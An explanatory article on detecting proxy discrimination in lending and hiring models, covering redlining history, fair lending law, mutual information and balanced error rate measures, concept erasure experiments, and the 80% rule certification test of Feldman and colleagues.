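# Auditing models for proxy discrimination by predicting one feature from the others

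## Redlining and why leaving race out of a model is not enough

Proxy discrimination is discrimination through a feature that stands in for a protected trait. A lender that is forbidden to consider an applicant's race can still roughly sort applicants by race if it uses something correlated with race, such as an address, even if nobody at the lender intends this. The problem is much older than computers, but it has become harder to spot now that statistical models fitted to records of past loans make or guide many lending decisions.

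A model used in decisions such as lending or hiring takes in facts about a person, called features (such as income, debts and ZIP code), and outputs a decision or a score. A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, that the law bars lenders, employers and others from using in certain decisions. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that reveals a protected attribute and can stand in for it. The proxy is simple if one feature is enough and complex if it takes several together. Anyone checking a model for proxies often faces a black box, meaning they can submit inputs and collect outputs but cannot look inside, perhaps because the company guards the model as a trade secret or offers it only over the internet.

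### Redlining and the laws against it

The best-known proxy for race is the neighbourhood. Redlining means denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* (2023) traces its official form in the United States to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), an agency founded in 1934 to insure home loans it judged "economically sound". FHA staff concluded that no loan could be sound in a neighbourhood where Black people lived or might come to live, because property values might fall over the 15 or 20 years of the loan. The FHA's 1938 Underwriting Manual warned of the "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups" and recommended covenants reserving houses for one race.

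Most people associate redlining with the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), whose surviving colour-coded city maps generally show Black neighbourhoods in red, the lowest grade. The maps probably mattered less than their fame suggests. *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022), a Chicago Fed brief, examines more than 16,000 loans that HOLC made or the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. HOLC had already made 90% of its loans when its map project began in 1935, and it lent to Black borrowers roughly in proportion to their share of homeowners. The FHA largely excluded them from the start. In Baltimore, it insured loans to only 25 Black households between 1935 and 1940, while HOLC made hundreds of loans to Black borrowers there. The FHA's own method of rating neighbourhoods was already close to a scoring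 model with location as an input. It used block-level data that relief programmes and the Census had collected, as Fishback, Rose and Snowden describe in the research behind the brief.

Congress responded with four laws, which *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) treats as the foundation of fair lending regulation. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 banned discrimination in housing and mortgages, including racially motivated redlining. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination in all types of credit, at first only on the basis of sex and marital status, and from 1976 also on the basis of race, religion, national origin and age. The other two laws work less directly. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to publish data on individual mortgage applications, and the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 requires banks to serve the low-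 and moderate-income areas where they operate.

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination, and proxies do not fit neatly into either. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected attribute, or on a proxy chosen to stand in for it. The Federal Reserve classifies redlining as disparate treatment, since the lender refuses to lend in an area because of its residents' race. Disparate impact means an unjustified difference in outcomes between groups under a rule that looks neutral. The idea goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court stopped a power company from hiring on the basis of intelligence tests and high school diplomas, both of which were closely correlated with race. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) point out in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* that a difference in outcomes is not enough to break the law, because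 an employer can defend the rule as a business necessity. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them is disputed, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped them from its regulation in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

Suppose a bank's programmers leave race out of a model but keep ZIP code because it helps predict who repays. Disparate treatment is hard to establish because they did not choose ZIP code to get at race. Whether ZIP code is still a proxy depends on the definition. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman (2025) sorts the competing definitions into three families and finds none of them right for every case. The first requires a statistical connection between the feature and the protected attribute. The second requires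 that connection to stem from past injustice. The third, used in US constitutional law, requires an intent to use the feature to select by race. An auditor outside the bank has data but no access to anyone's motives, which is why the definition of a proxy as a feature that reveals the attribute belongs to the statistical family.

### Redundant encoding

Deleting race from a model's inputs, an approach computer scientists call "fairness through blindness", is not enough to prevent discrimination. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) explains that membership in a group usually has a redundant encoding, meaning that other data carry the same information. For example, deleting a man's answer on Facebook to whether he is interested in men or women would almost certainly not hide that he is gay, because it can be inferred from the stated preferences of his male friends.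 An informal study had found a threshold for making this inference. The information may also be spread across months or years of online activity without appearing in any particular entry, which makes the activity a complex proxy. A redundant encoding can do harm even if nobody knows it exists. The paper classes redlining as a familiar case, in which a person's neighbourhood encodes their race.

A model can end up using proxies for race even if nobody intends to discriminate. Race helps predict many outcomes that lenders care about, including repayment, so a model trained to predict repayment will tend to use features that carry the same predictive information. Hellman argues that if the law forbade using ZIP code as well as race, training would find another feature that tracks race slightly less well, and then another if that one were forbidden too.

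An applicant's address still carries information about race. *Decomposing Discrimination (2026)* reports that, among people who applied for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022, the average Black applicant's census tract (a small area used for statistics) had 57.7% minority residents, against 27.2% for the average White applicant. A gap of about 30 points can help a model infer race, although these averages don't show how often it would be right about an individual applicant.

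Language models' mortgage decisions can change with the neighbourhood even when the applicant stays the same. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open language models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications from tracts with large minority populations. One version was the application as recorded. The other replaced the tract's relative income and minority share with those of a majority-White tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. Neither version stated the applicant's race. Three of the four models refused the minority-tract version significantly more often, and the fourth showed almost no difference. The gap was widest for Hispanic tracts in New York, where one model refused 54.7% of the minority-tract versions and 34.0% of the others. The prompt stated the tract's minority percentage, which is an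 unusually direct proxy, and a ZIP code alone might have had less effect. But telling the models to disregard neighbourhood make-up did not consistently shrink the gaps.

Bias can run in an unexpected direction. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform whose algorithm excludes race and gender. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned lower profits than loans to other groups, which suggests that these borrowers had received relatively favourable prices. Checking that race was not among the inputs would not have revealed this. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) calls the false hope that excluding inputs makes an algorithm non-discriminatory the "algorithmic myth of colorblindness", and wants regulators to test algorithms' outputs instead. Testing outputs is the right approach, but a gap in outcomes does not by itself show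 how much a model's behaviour depends on information about race.

### Direct and indirect influence

*Auditing black-box models for indirect influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways a feature can affect a model's output. Direct influence comes from the model using the feature itself, and indirect influence comes from the model using other features that carry information about it. If a redlining rule uses only ZIP codes, race has no direct influence on its decisions but may have a large indirect influence.

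A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 in each of two racial groups, living in two ZIP codes, North and South. In group 0, 80% of applicants live in South, compared with 20% in group 1. The lender's model does not use race as an input, and it approves everyone in North and no one in South.

| | South (refused) | North (approved) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 400 | 100 | 20% |
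| Group 1 | 100 | 400 | 80% |

The approval rates differ by 60 percentage points. An auditor wants to know how much the model's decisions depend on information about race, and could try two simple tests.

Auditors usually measure a feature's influence by replacing its values with random noise and seeing how much the model's performance suffers. Here, the auditor shuffles the race entries among the applicants and runs the model again. None of the 1,000 decisions changes, because the model doesn't use race. The test correctly shows that race has no direct influence, but it is useless for judging the lender, because the result would be zero however segregated the two ZIP codes were.

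The next step is to remove race and ZIP code together. A finished model generally expects a value in every field, so in practice the auditor shuffles both columns. Half of all applicants live in North, so after the shuffle each person has an even chance of being assigned to North, whatever their group. Approval rates become about 50% in both groups, and about 500 of the 1,000 decisions change.

But the test has measured the model's reliance on ZIP code, not the link between its decisions and race. If a second city had 250 people from each group in every ZIP code, ZIP code would reveal nothing about race, and both groups would have an approval rate of 50% before any shuffling. Shuffling the columns would still change about 500 decisions. The test gives about the same result in both cities, although the model's decisions are closely tied to race in the first and unrelated to it in the second.

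Shuffling ZIP codes also removes their legitimate information about the loan. Hellman notes that real ZIP codes track wealth and income, which both help to predict repayment. Or suppose that South lies on a flood plain. Flood risk affects the value of the house behind a mortgage, whoever lives in it. Shuffling removes that information along with the racial signal, so a drop in the model's accuracy afterwards could come from either loss. Adler and colleagues add that other features may also carry information about race. If the model also used the branch where each person applied, and branches drew on different neighbourhoods, race would still influence its predictions through the branch after the auditor had shuffled the ZIP codes. Shuffling every suspect feature would remove more of that influence, but also more of the legitimate information.

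The auditor needs a more precise method that removes from the other features only what they reveal about race. Adler and colleagues' audit does this in four steps. First, the auditor tries to predict race from the remaining features. This is easy in the example, because predicting group 0 for South and group 1 for North is right for 800 of the 1,000 applicants. Second, the auditor obscures race by altering those features as little as possible until no such prediction does better than chance. Prediction is scored by the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates within each group. Third, the auditor reruns the same model on the altered data without retraining it. Fourth, the auditor compares the new outputs with the old. The size of the change measures how much the model relied on race, directly or through proxies.

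## Measuring a feature's information content by predicting it

The audit's first step is to try to predict race from the other features. This relies on the principle that a feature's information content "can be estimated by trying to predict it from the remaining features", as Adler and colleagues write. They credit the idea to Feldman and colleagues, who imagined Alice running a decision-making algorithm and Bob checking it for bias using only the data. If Bob can't predict the protected attribute from the other attributes, the algorithm is fair "with respect to Bob". Adler and colleagues extended the test from protected attributes to any feature.

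"Information content" is a slightly misleading name for how much the other features reveal about a feature. It doesn't measure how much the feature varies or how much a model relies on it. Suppose a lender flips a coin for every applicant and records the result. The column varies as much as a yes/no column can, but nothing else in the file helps to predict it, so its information content is zero. If the file also gives each applicant's height in both inches and centimetres, each of those columns predicts the other perfectly, so both have high information content even if the lender's model ignores them.

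### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. If an attribute A takes each value a with probability p(a), its entropy is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

For two groups with shares p and 1 − p, this is the binary entropy, h(p). It equals 1 bit if the groups are the same size, 0.469 bits if one group makes up 10% of applicants, and zero if everyone belongs to the same group.

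Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. If X stands for the remaining features, then

I(A; X) = H(A) − H(A | X)

where H(A | X) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once X is known. In the hypothetical lender's city, the two groups are the same size, so without the ZIP code an applicant's race has an entropy of 1 bit. Each ZIP code contains an 80–20 mix, and h(0.2) is 0.722 bits. The ZIP code therefore reveals 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits about race.

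Mutual information is zero only if the two variables are statistically independent. Monnier, George and colleagues use this property in *MIFair* to define fairness for a model's outputs. Mutual information also captures any kind of relationship, including nonlinear ones that correlation can miss, as Incremona, Pozzi and colleagues (2026) note in *A differentiable and uncertainty-aware mutual information regularizer for bias mitigation*. For example, if people in their twenties and seventies tend to hold a certain kind of account and people in between don't, holding the account may have no correlation with age but still carry a lot of information about it.

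Mutual information is hard to calculate from real data. The formula requires the probability of every combination of features, and 20 features with 10 possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) describes several estimators meant to avoid this problem and reports that they either scale badly or have large errors. An auditor can instead train a predictor and measure how often it is wrong.

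### The balanced error rate

For two groups, the formula for the balanced error rate (BER) is

BER = ½ × (error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1)

The ZIP-code predictor in the example is wrong about 20% of each group, so its BER is 0.20.

The ordinary error rate can miss a proxy if one group is small. Suppose group 1 made up only 10% of applicants, but 80% of each group still lived in its usual ZIP code. Even in North, only 31% of applicants would then belong to group 1, so the most accurate strategy would be to guess group 0 for everyone. That strategy is wrong 10% of the time, and knowing the ZIP code would not lower the error rate. However, guessing group 0 for everyone has a BER of 0.50, because it is wrong about nobody in group 0 and everybody in group 1, while predicting from the ZIP code gives a BER of 0.20.

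With more than two groups, Adler and colleagues average the error rates across all the groups, so the BER of a random guess among five groups is 0.8. Feldman and colleagues instead compare each minority group with the majority separately, because they think this reflects how the law currently treats discrimination.

An auditor trains the predictor so that both groups' errors carry the same total weight, regardless of group size. Finding the linear predictor with the lowest BER is computationally intractable in general, so Feldman and colleagues minimize a smoother substitute. The auditor should then test the predictor on people who were not in its training data, because it could have memorized which address belongs to whom.

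There is a limit to how low the BER can go, and it depends only on how differently the features are distributed in the two groups. A predictor guesses group 1 for some set S of feature values and group 0 for the rest. Let P₀(S) and P₁(S) be the shares of groups 0 and 1 that fall in S. The predictor is wrong about a share P₀(S) of group 0 and a share 1 − P₁(S) of group 1, so

BER = ½ × [P₀(S) + 1 − P₁(S)] = ½ × [1 − (P₁(S) − P₀(S))]

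The best predictor makes the gap P₁(S) − P₀(S) as large as possible, by including in S every combination of features that is more common in group 1 than in group 0. This largest gap is the total variation distance between the groups. It is 0 if the features have the same distribution in both groups and 1 if the groups have no combination of features in common. So

lowest possible BER = (1 − total variation distance) / 2

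In the example, S is North, the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the lowest BER any predictor can achieve from the ZIP code alone is 0.20. The lender approves exactly the people in S, so the gap is also the 60-point difference in its approval rates. Because of this link, predictability puts a limit on disparate impact.

### Converting error rates into bits

If the groups are the same size, the lowest possible BER sets a lower and an upper bound on the mutual information. The best predictor guesses whichever group is more likely given a person's features. Let e be its chance of being wrong about that person, which is at most ½. The average of e over everyone is the lowest possible BER. The remaining uncertainty about the person's group is h(e), so the average of h(e) is H(A | X).

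The curve h(e) rises from 0 at e = 0 to 1 at e = ½, bulging upward on the way. Because of the bulge, it never falls below the straight line 2e, so the average of h(e) is at least 2 × BER. The bulge also means that the average of h(e) is at most h of the average, which is h(BER). (This is Jensen's inequality.) Subtracting both limits from the initial 1 bit gives

1 − h(BER) ≤ I(A; X) ≤ 1 − 2 × BER

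| Lowest possible BER | Least mutual information (bits) | Most mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the lender's city, the mutual information is at the lower limit for its BER because the predictor is equally unsure about every applicant. Another city could have three ZIP codes, with 300 applicants from group 0 in the first, 300 from group 1 in the second, and 200 from each group in the third. A predictor is always right in the first two and can only guess in the third, so its BER is again 0.20. The ZIP code identifies the race of 60% of applicants and gives no information about the rest, so the mutual information is 0.6 bits, the upper limit for that BER. The BER counts mistakes, whereas mutual information also depends on how certain each guess is, so an auditor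 who reports only the BER could not tell the two cities apart.

The bounds don't apply directly to groups of different sizes. If group 1 is 10% of applicants in the example, the BER is still 0.20, but the mutual information is only 0.105 bits, because there is less uncertainty about race to begin with. The auditor can still use the bounds by weighting the groups equally.

### Numerical features

For a numerical feature such as income, the simplest approach is to run a linear regression of the feature on all the others. The result, R², is the share of the feature's variance that the others account for. Statisticians often convert it into the variance inflation factor (VIF):

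VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Statisticians use the variance inflation factor (VIF) to check for a common problem in regression. If the other features nearly determine one feature, the regression can't separate that feature's effect from theirs, and its estimate of the effect becomes unreliable. The VIF is the factor by which this overlap inflates the variance of the estimate. An auditor can also use it to measure how much the other features reveal about that one.

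The link to mutual information is exact if the features are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a multivariate bell curve. A Gaussian variable with variance σ² has an entropy of ½ ln(2πeσ²). Knowing the other features reduces its variance from σ² to (1 − R²)σ². Subtracting the second entropy from the first leaves

I = ½ ln[1 / (1 − R²)] = ½ ln(VIF)

The natural logarithm gives the mutual information in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. If R² is 0.75, the VIF is 4 and the mutual information is 1 bit. Knowing the other features then cuts the feature's variance to a quarter and its standard deviation to a half. An R² of 0.9 gives a VIF of 10, or about 1.66 bits.

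Real incomes and debts are not Gaussian, and a linear regression misses relationships like the one between age and having an account popular with people in their twenties and seventies. A low VIF therefore shows only that a linear formula predicts a feature badly, and a nonlinear model may still predict it well.

### Segregation as mutual information

If the only other feature is where people live, then measuring how well it reveals race is the same as measuring segregation. Theil's information index, named after the economist Henri Theil, starts with the entropy of a city's overall racial mix. It subtracts the average entropy of the neighbourhoods' mixes, weighted by population, and divides the result by the city's entropy. The difference is the mutual information between race and neighbourhood, so

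Theil's index = I(race; neighbourhood) / H(race)

The index is 0 if every neighbourhood has the same mix as the city and 1 if every neighbourhood contains only one group. The lender's city has an index of 0.278, the same as its mutual information, because its race entropy is 1 bit. Dividing by the entropy makes cities with different racial mixes easier to compare. If group 1 is only 10% of applicants, the mutual information falls from 0.278 to 0.105 bits, but the index falls only to 0.105 / 0.469, or about 0.22.

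Another common measure of segregation, the dissimilarity index, is directly related to the BER. The index is the share of one group that would have to move for both groups to be spread across neighbourhoods in the same proportions. In the example, 300 of the 500 people in group 0 would have to move from South to North, so the index is 0.6. For two groups, the index equals the total variation distance between their distributions across neighbourhoods, and the lowest possible BER for a predictor that uses only the neighbourhood is (1 − dissimilarity) / 2.

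In the New York mortgage data from *Decomposing Discrimination*, the average Black applicant's census tract had a minority share 30.5 percentage points higher than the average White applicant's. Because minority share runs from 0 to 100%, a gap that large requires a total variation distance of at least 0.305 between the two groups' distributions. Some cut-off in minority share must therefore separate Black from White applicants with a BER of 0.35 or less. With the two groups weighted equally, the tract carries at least 0.07 bits of information about an applicant's group. These bounds are conservative, and a predictor given the applicants' actual tracts might do much better.

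### When a predictor fails

A predictor's success is much stronger evidence than its failure. If it identifies race better than chance in a large sample of new applicants, the other features must contain information about race. If it does no better than chance, the information may be absent, or the predictor may be too weak to find it. Similarly, any predictor's BER gives a valid lower bound on mutual information, because the best possible predictor would do at least as well. The upper bound requires the BER of the best possible predictor, and an auditor can rarely be sure of having found that predictor.

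Adler and colleagues count a feature as removed only if no function can predict it from the rest of the data, but nobody can try every function. The certificate that Feldman and colleagues propose for a dataset likewise assumes an optimal classifier. They add that although better learning algorithms are more likely to pick up subtle proxies, an auditor can use the same algorithms to detect them.

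A weak predictor is especially likely to miss complex proxies. Suppose a river divides a city, and half of each racial group lives on each side. People in group 0 use the bank branch on their own side, while people in group 1 use the branch across the river, near their work. Neither address nor branch helps predict race on its own, but the two together determine it. Logistic regression, a standard method that gives each feature its own weight and adds up the results, would give everyone a 50% chance of being in group 1. A decision tree that checked the address and then the branch would classify everyone correctly.

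Xu and colleagues turned this dependence on the predictor into a definition. They start by choosing a family V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions or all neural networks of a certain size. Each predictor assigns a probability to every possible value of A, and its penalty for each person is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true value. H_V(A | X) is the lowest average penalty that any member of the family can achieve with the features, and H_V(A) is the lowest without them. The usable information is the difference:

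I_V(X → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | X)

In the city with the river, the address and branch contain 1 bit of usable information about race for decision trees and none for logistic regression. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. R² is also a special case, because for linear predictors whose errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, the usable information about a numerical feature is R² times the feature's variance, apart from a constant factor that depends on the units.

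The authors' main example is an encrypted message. In principle, it contains as much information as the original text, since someone with unlimited computing power could decode it. For a reader without the key, it contains almost no usable information. Decoding the message increases the usable information, but it can't increase mutual information, because processing data never adds to the information they contain about something else. *Data Checklist* (2024) resolves this apparent contradiction by explaining that processing only makes existing information easier to use and creates no new information.

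Restricting the family also makes the quantity easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate from a finite sample typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as long as the family is not too complex. A simple family therefore gives a reliable estimate, but only of what that family can predict, and a richer family needs more data. For an audit, a sensible minimum is a family at least as powerful as the model being audited. If a lender uses a neural network, a logistic regression's failure to predict race is little reassurance, because the network may detect patterns that the regression cannot.

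### Experiments with stronger predictors

The clearest experiments try to remove race or gender from a text encoding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a text. An early paper, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018), trained a neural network to judge whether tweets were positive or negative. A second network, called the adversary, tried to predict the author's race from the encoding, and the first network learned to produce encodings from which the adversary could not predict it. The race labels were estimated from the author's location and choice of words. Half the tweets carried each label, so a random guess would be right 50% of the time.

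After 50 rounds of training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, so the information seemed to be gone. The researchers then froze the encodings and trained a new predictor on them from scratch. It was right 56.0% of the time on the same tweets and 59.7% on a much larger set of unseen ones. The new predictor had the same design as the adversary, so size can't explain its success. The encodings had kept changing during the adversary's training to make its predictions fail, but they stayed fixed while the new predictor trained. A larger adversary did not help remove race in this task, and using five adversaries at once lowered the new predictor's accuracy only to 54.8%.

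These leaks are small in absolute terms, but the adversary's score had suggested there were none. Because the groups were balanced, an accuracy of 59.7% corresponds to a BER of 0.403, which guarantees only about 0.03 bits of mutual information.

Changing the type of predictor can make a bigger difference. Xu and colleagues trained encodings of three common fairness datasets to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of predictors, then tried to recover the attribute with another family. The encodings usually protected best against the family they were trained to resist. In one case, they trained an encoding against a method that compares each person with similar people, and a simple neural network recovered the attribute with an AUC of 0.857. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1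 is perfect.

More recent work has found the same weakness in better removal methods. Some of these guarantee that no linear predictor can recover the attribute, but nonlinear predictors often still can. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) tested three methods designed to stop nonlinear predictors as well. On a set of tweets, these reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting race from 88.0% to between 54% and 57%, where chance was 50%. Description length, which reflects how hard it is to predict the attribute to a given accuracy, more than doubled, so the remaining information was much harder to extract. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tried several nonlinear predictors on each encoding and reported the most accurate one, which is a good rule for auditors too. In its main comparisons,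 even the best earlier method left race or gender predictable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. The paper's own method brought accuracy close to chance.

Accuracy close to chance doesn't prove that an attribute is gone. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) argue that existing nonlinear methods leave it uncertain whether an attribute has been removed or is just harder to recover. They prove that their own method would hide the attribute from every possible predictor under ideal conditions, including full independence between the encoding and the attribute. Training on a finite sample may not meet those conditions, so they also test whether newly trained predictors fail to recover the attribute.

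## What the predictability of race says about possible disparate impact

If the other features reveal little about race, a model that relies on them can't approve one racial group much more often than another. The gap between two groups' approval rates is at most 1 − 2 × BER, where BER is the balanced error rate of the best possible predictor of race. Feldman and colleagues used this link to design a test, which they call certification, for whether any model could produce a disparate impact from a given set of data. The auditor needs each applicant's features and race and a record of past decisions, but doesn't need to see the model, so a lender can keep it secret.

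A certificate should cover every model that uses only the tested features, whatever outcome the model predicts. It can't cover a model that takes race as an input, so Feldman and colleagues assume that the company isn't lying when it says it left race out.

### The 80% rule

The auditor first needs a cut-off for how unequal outcomes must be to count as a disparate impact. Feldman and colleagues borrowed theirs from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against discrimination at work. In guidelines that it adopted with three other agencies, the EEOC (1978) compares groups' selection rates, such as the share of each group's applicants whom an employer hires. The agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. This is called the 80% rule, or the four-fifths rule.

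Let π₀ be the selection rate of the disadvantaged group and π₁ the selection rate of the other group. In Feldman and colleagues' version, there is a disparate impact if

π₀ / π₁ ≤ 0.8

The hypothetical lender approves 20% of group 0 and 80% of group 1, so its ratio is 0.25, far below the cut-off.

The EEOC allows exceptions in both directions. Suppose a small firm hires two of five Black applicants and three of five White applicants. The ratio is 0.67, but one more Black hire would have made the rates equal, so the agencies may disregard it. A large firm might hire 45% of 10,000 Black applicants and 50% of 10,000 White applicants. Its ratio of 0.9 passes, but the gap is about seven standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The agencies may count the gap as a disparate impact if it also matters in practice. Feldman and colleagues leave out these exceptions and acknowledge that their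 definition ignores statistical significance.

### Treating a decision as a guess about race

The paper's main theorem connects the 80% rule to the BER. The first step is to treat each decision as a guess about race, by guessing group 1 for everyone the lender approves and group 0 for everyone it refuses. The guesses are wrong about the share π₀ of group 0 that it approves and the share 1 − π₁ of group 1 that it refuses, so

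BER = ½ × (π₀ + 1 − π₁)

Now suppose the decisions break the 80% rule. Then π₁ must be at least π₀ / 0.8, which is 1.25π₀. The BER is highest when π₁ is as low as possible, so

BER ≤ ½ × (1 + π₀ − 1.25π₀) = ½ − π₀/8

The paper's threshold is ½ − β/8, where β is the disadvantaged group's selection rate. Any set of decisions that breaks the 80% rule also predicts race with a BER at or below this threshold.

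The argument also works in reverse. A lender could approve everyone whom a predictor of race places in group 1. β is then the share of group 0 that the predictor wrongly places in group 1. If the predictor's BER is no higher than ½ − β/8, the lender's approvals break the 80% rule.

| Selection rate of group 0 (β) | Lowest selection rate of group 1 that breaks the rule | BER threshold |
|---|---|---|
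| 80% | 100% | 0.400 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.438 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.475 |
| 5% | 6.25% | 0.494 |
| 0.5% | 0.625% | 0.499 |

The threshold never needs to be lower than 0.4, because a lender that approves more than 80% of group 0 can't break the rule even if it approves everyone in group 1. In the hypothetical lender's city, β is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.475. ZIP code predicts race with a BER of 0.20, well below that, so the data fail the test.

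The theorem holds for any cut-off τ, not just 80%, with a threshold of ½ − β(1/τ − 1)/2. A stricter cut-off of 0.9 would raise the threshold in the lender's city from 0.475 to 0.489.

### What a certificate guarantees

To certify a dataset, the auditor trains a predictor of race to minimize BER and estimates β from the recorded decisions. If the predictor's BER is above the threshold, Feldman and colleagues declare the data free from disparate impact. They reason that a model that broke the 80% rule would predict race with a lower BER than this predictor, which is impossible if the predictor is the best one for those features.

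The test can miss possible disparate impact because the auditor estimates β from past decisions, and a future model might approve a much smaller share of group 0. Suppose the best predictor of race has a BER of 0.48 and past decisions approved 20% of group 0. The threshold is 0.475, so the data pass. Another lender then uses the same features to offer an exclusive loan, and approves 0.5% of group 0 and 4% of group 1. This is possible because a BER of 0.48 allows a gap of up to 4 percentage points, and this gap is only 3.5. But the ratio of approval rates is 0.125, half the ratio in the segregated city. With the correct threshold for this lender, 0.499, the data would have failed.

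The guarantee does hold for any model that approves at least as large a share of group 0 as the past decisions did. An auditor can also work out exactly how far it extends. Setting the threshold equal to the best BER and solving for β gives

β = 4 × (1 − 2 × BER)

With a BER of 0.48, no model that approves more than 16% of group 0 can break the 80% rule on these data, but a more selective model might.

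The same problem can cause false alarms. Suppose the only feature is whether an applicant has a savings account, and 50% of group 0 and 54% of group 1 have one. The best BER is again 0.48. If past decisions approved only 5% of group 0, the threshold is 0.494, so the data fail the test. But no model using this feature could break the 80% rule. Approving only savers gives a ratio of 0.93, and approving only non-savers slightly favours group 0.

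These errors arise because the 80% rule divides one selection rate by the other, while the BER depends on the difference between them. A gap of 3.5 points barely changes the ratio if a lender approves half of all applicants, but changes it a great deal if the lender approves one in fifty. To rule out a disparate impact from every possible model, an auditor would have to show that every combination of features is less than 1.25 times as common in group 1 as in group 0. The auditor can't show this with the BER, because a rare combination barely affects it.

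Feldman and colleagues recognize part of the problem. They note that the bound "becomes vacuous" as β approaches zero, and suggest that a company might exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them. That would lower β and push the threshold towards 0.5, so the theorem would guarantee almost nothing about how well a predictor could identify the group. But the trick would also make the disparity in hiring more obvious to anyone with the hiring records. If a company hires 10 people from a group and interviews 200 instead of 100, it halves both β and the group's selection ratio.

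Testing against a threshold so close to 0.5 also requires a lot of data. To distinguish a BER of 0.48 from a threshold of 0.475 by two standard errors, an auditor would have to test the predictor on about 20,000 people from each group. If β is uncertain, Feldman and colleagues recommend using the lowest plausible value, because this gives the highest threshold and makes the test harder to pass.

### Experiments on three datasets

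Feldman and colleagues tried the test on three datasets. The smallest comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a Supreme Court case about a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. The city had discarded the results because they had a disparate impact on minority candidates, and the Court ruled that discarding them was disparate treatment of the other candidates. The data cover 118 candidates, and the protected attribute is race. The researchers counted everyone with a combined score of at least 70% as promoted.

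The German Credit data classify 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks. The protected attribute is age, split at 25, where earlier researchers had found the most discrimination. The Adult Income data record whether each of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is gender.

The researchers used the original version of each dataset and 20 versions in which they had obscured the protected attribute to varying degrees. For each version, they measured the BER of predicting the protected attribute. They also trained three standard types of classifier (logistic regression, a support vector machine and naive Bayes) to predict the outcome, and calculated the ratio of the two groups' selection rates on test data.

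The results broadly supported the test. All three original datasets produced ratios below 0.8. No version with a BER above the threshold had a ratio much below 0.8. The test wrongly declared data safe (a false positive) only in a few cases very close to the threshold, which the researchers attribute to errors in estimating β. Some classifiers had acceptable ratios on data that failed the test, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because failing means only that some classifier could have a disparate impact. For every version that failed, at least one of the three classifiers had a ratio close to or below 0.8.

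On several versions of the Adult data, naive Bayes predicted gender with a BER of 0.5, but the ratio of selection rates still varied from version to version. The paper's explanation is that the BER can't rise above 0.5, while the fairness of the income predictions can still improve. But if the income classifier selects men and women at different rates, its decisions predict gender better than chance. The lowest possible BER must therefore have been below 0.5, and the gender predictor missed information that the income classifier used.

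The experiments are a fairly weak test of the guarantee. Each classifier was built to predict the recorded outcomes, and none was designed to be as selective as the lender with the exclusive loan. The Ricci test set had only about 39 people, so the standard error of a BER near 0.5 would be about 0.08. The threshold is at most 0.1 below 0.5, so a pass on so few people would be weak evidence. The researchers also dropped features with unordered categories, such as job type, because their method of obscuring requires ordered values. A certificate for the remaining features would not cover a model that used the dropped ones.

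### The 80% rule and the law

A court could still find disparate impact even if a dataset passes the test. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) argues that computer scientists have mistaken a rule of thumb, the 80% rule, for a legal definition of disparate impact. Breaking the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find one. Regulators with limited resources use the rule outside court, and only for employment. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. They also have to decide which population to compare with, such as everyone in a city or only the people in one borough, and whether a business necessity justifies the practice.

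Watkins and colleagues also point out that the EEOC compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, but Feldman and colleagues changed the rule to compare each group with the majority group. If an employer hires 40% of applicants from the majority and 60% from a minority, the EEOC's ratio is 0.67, which is evidence of a disparate impact on the majority. Feldman and colleagues' ratio is 1.5, which doesn't count as disparate impact under their definition.

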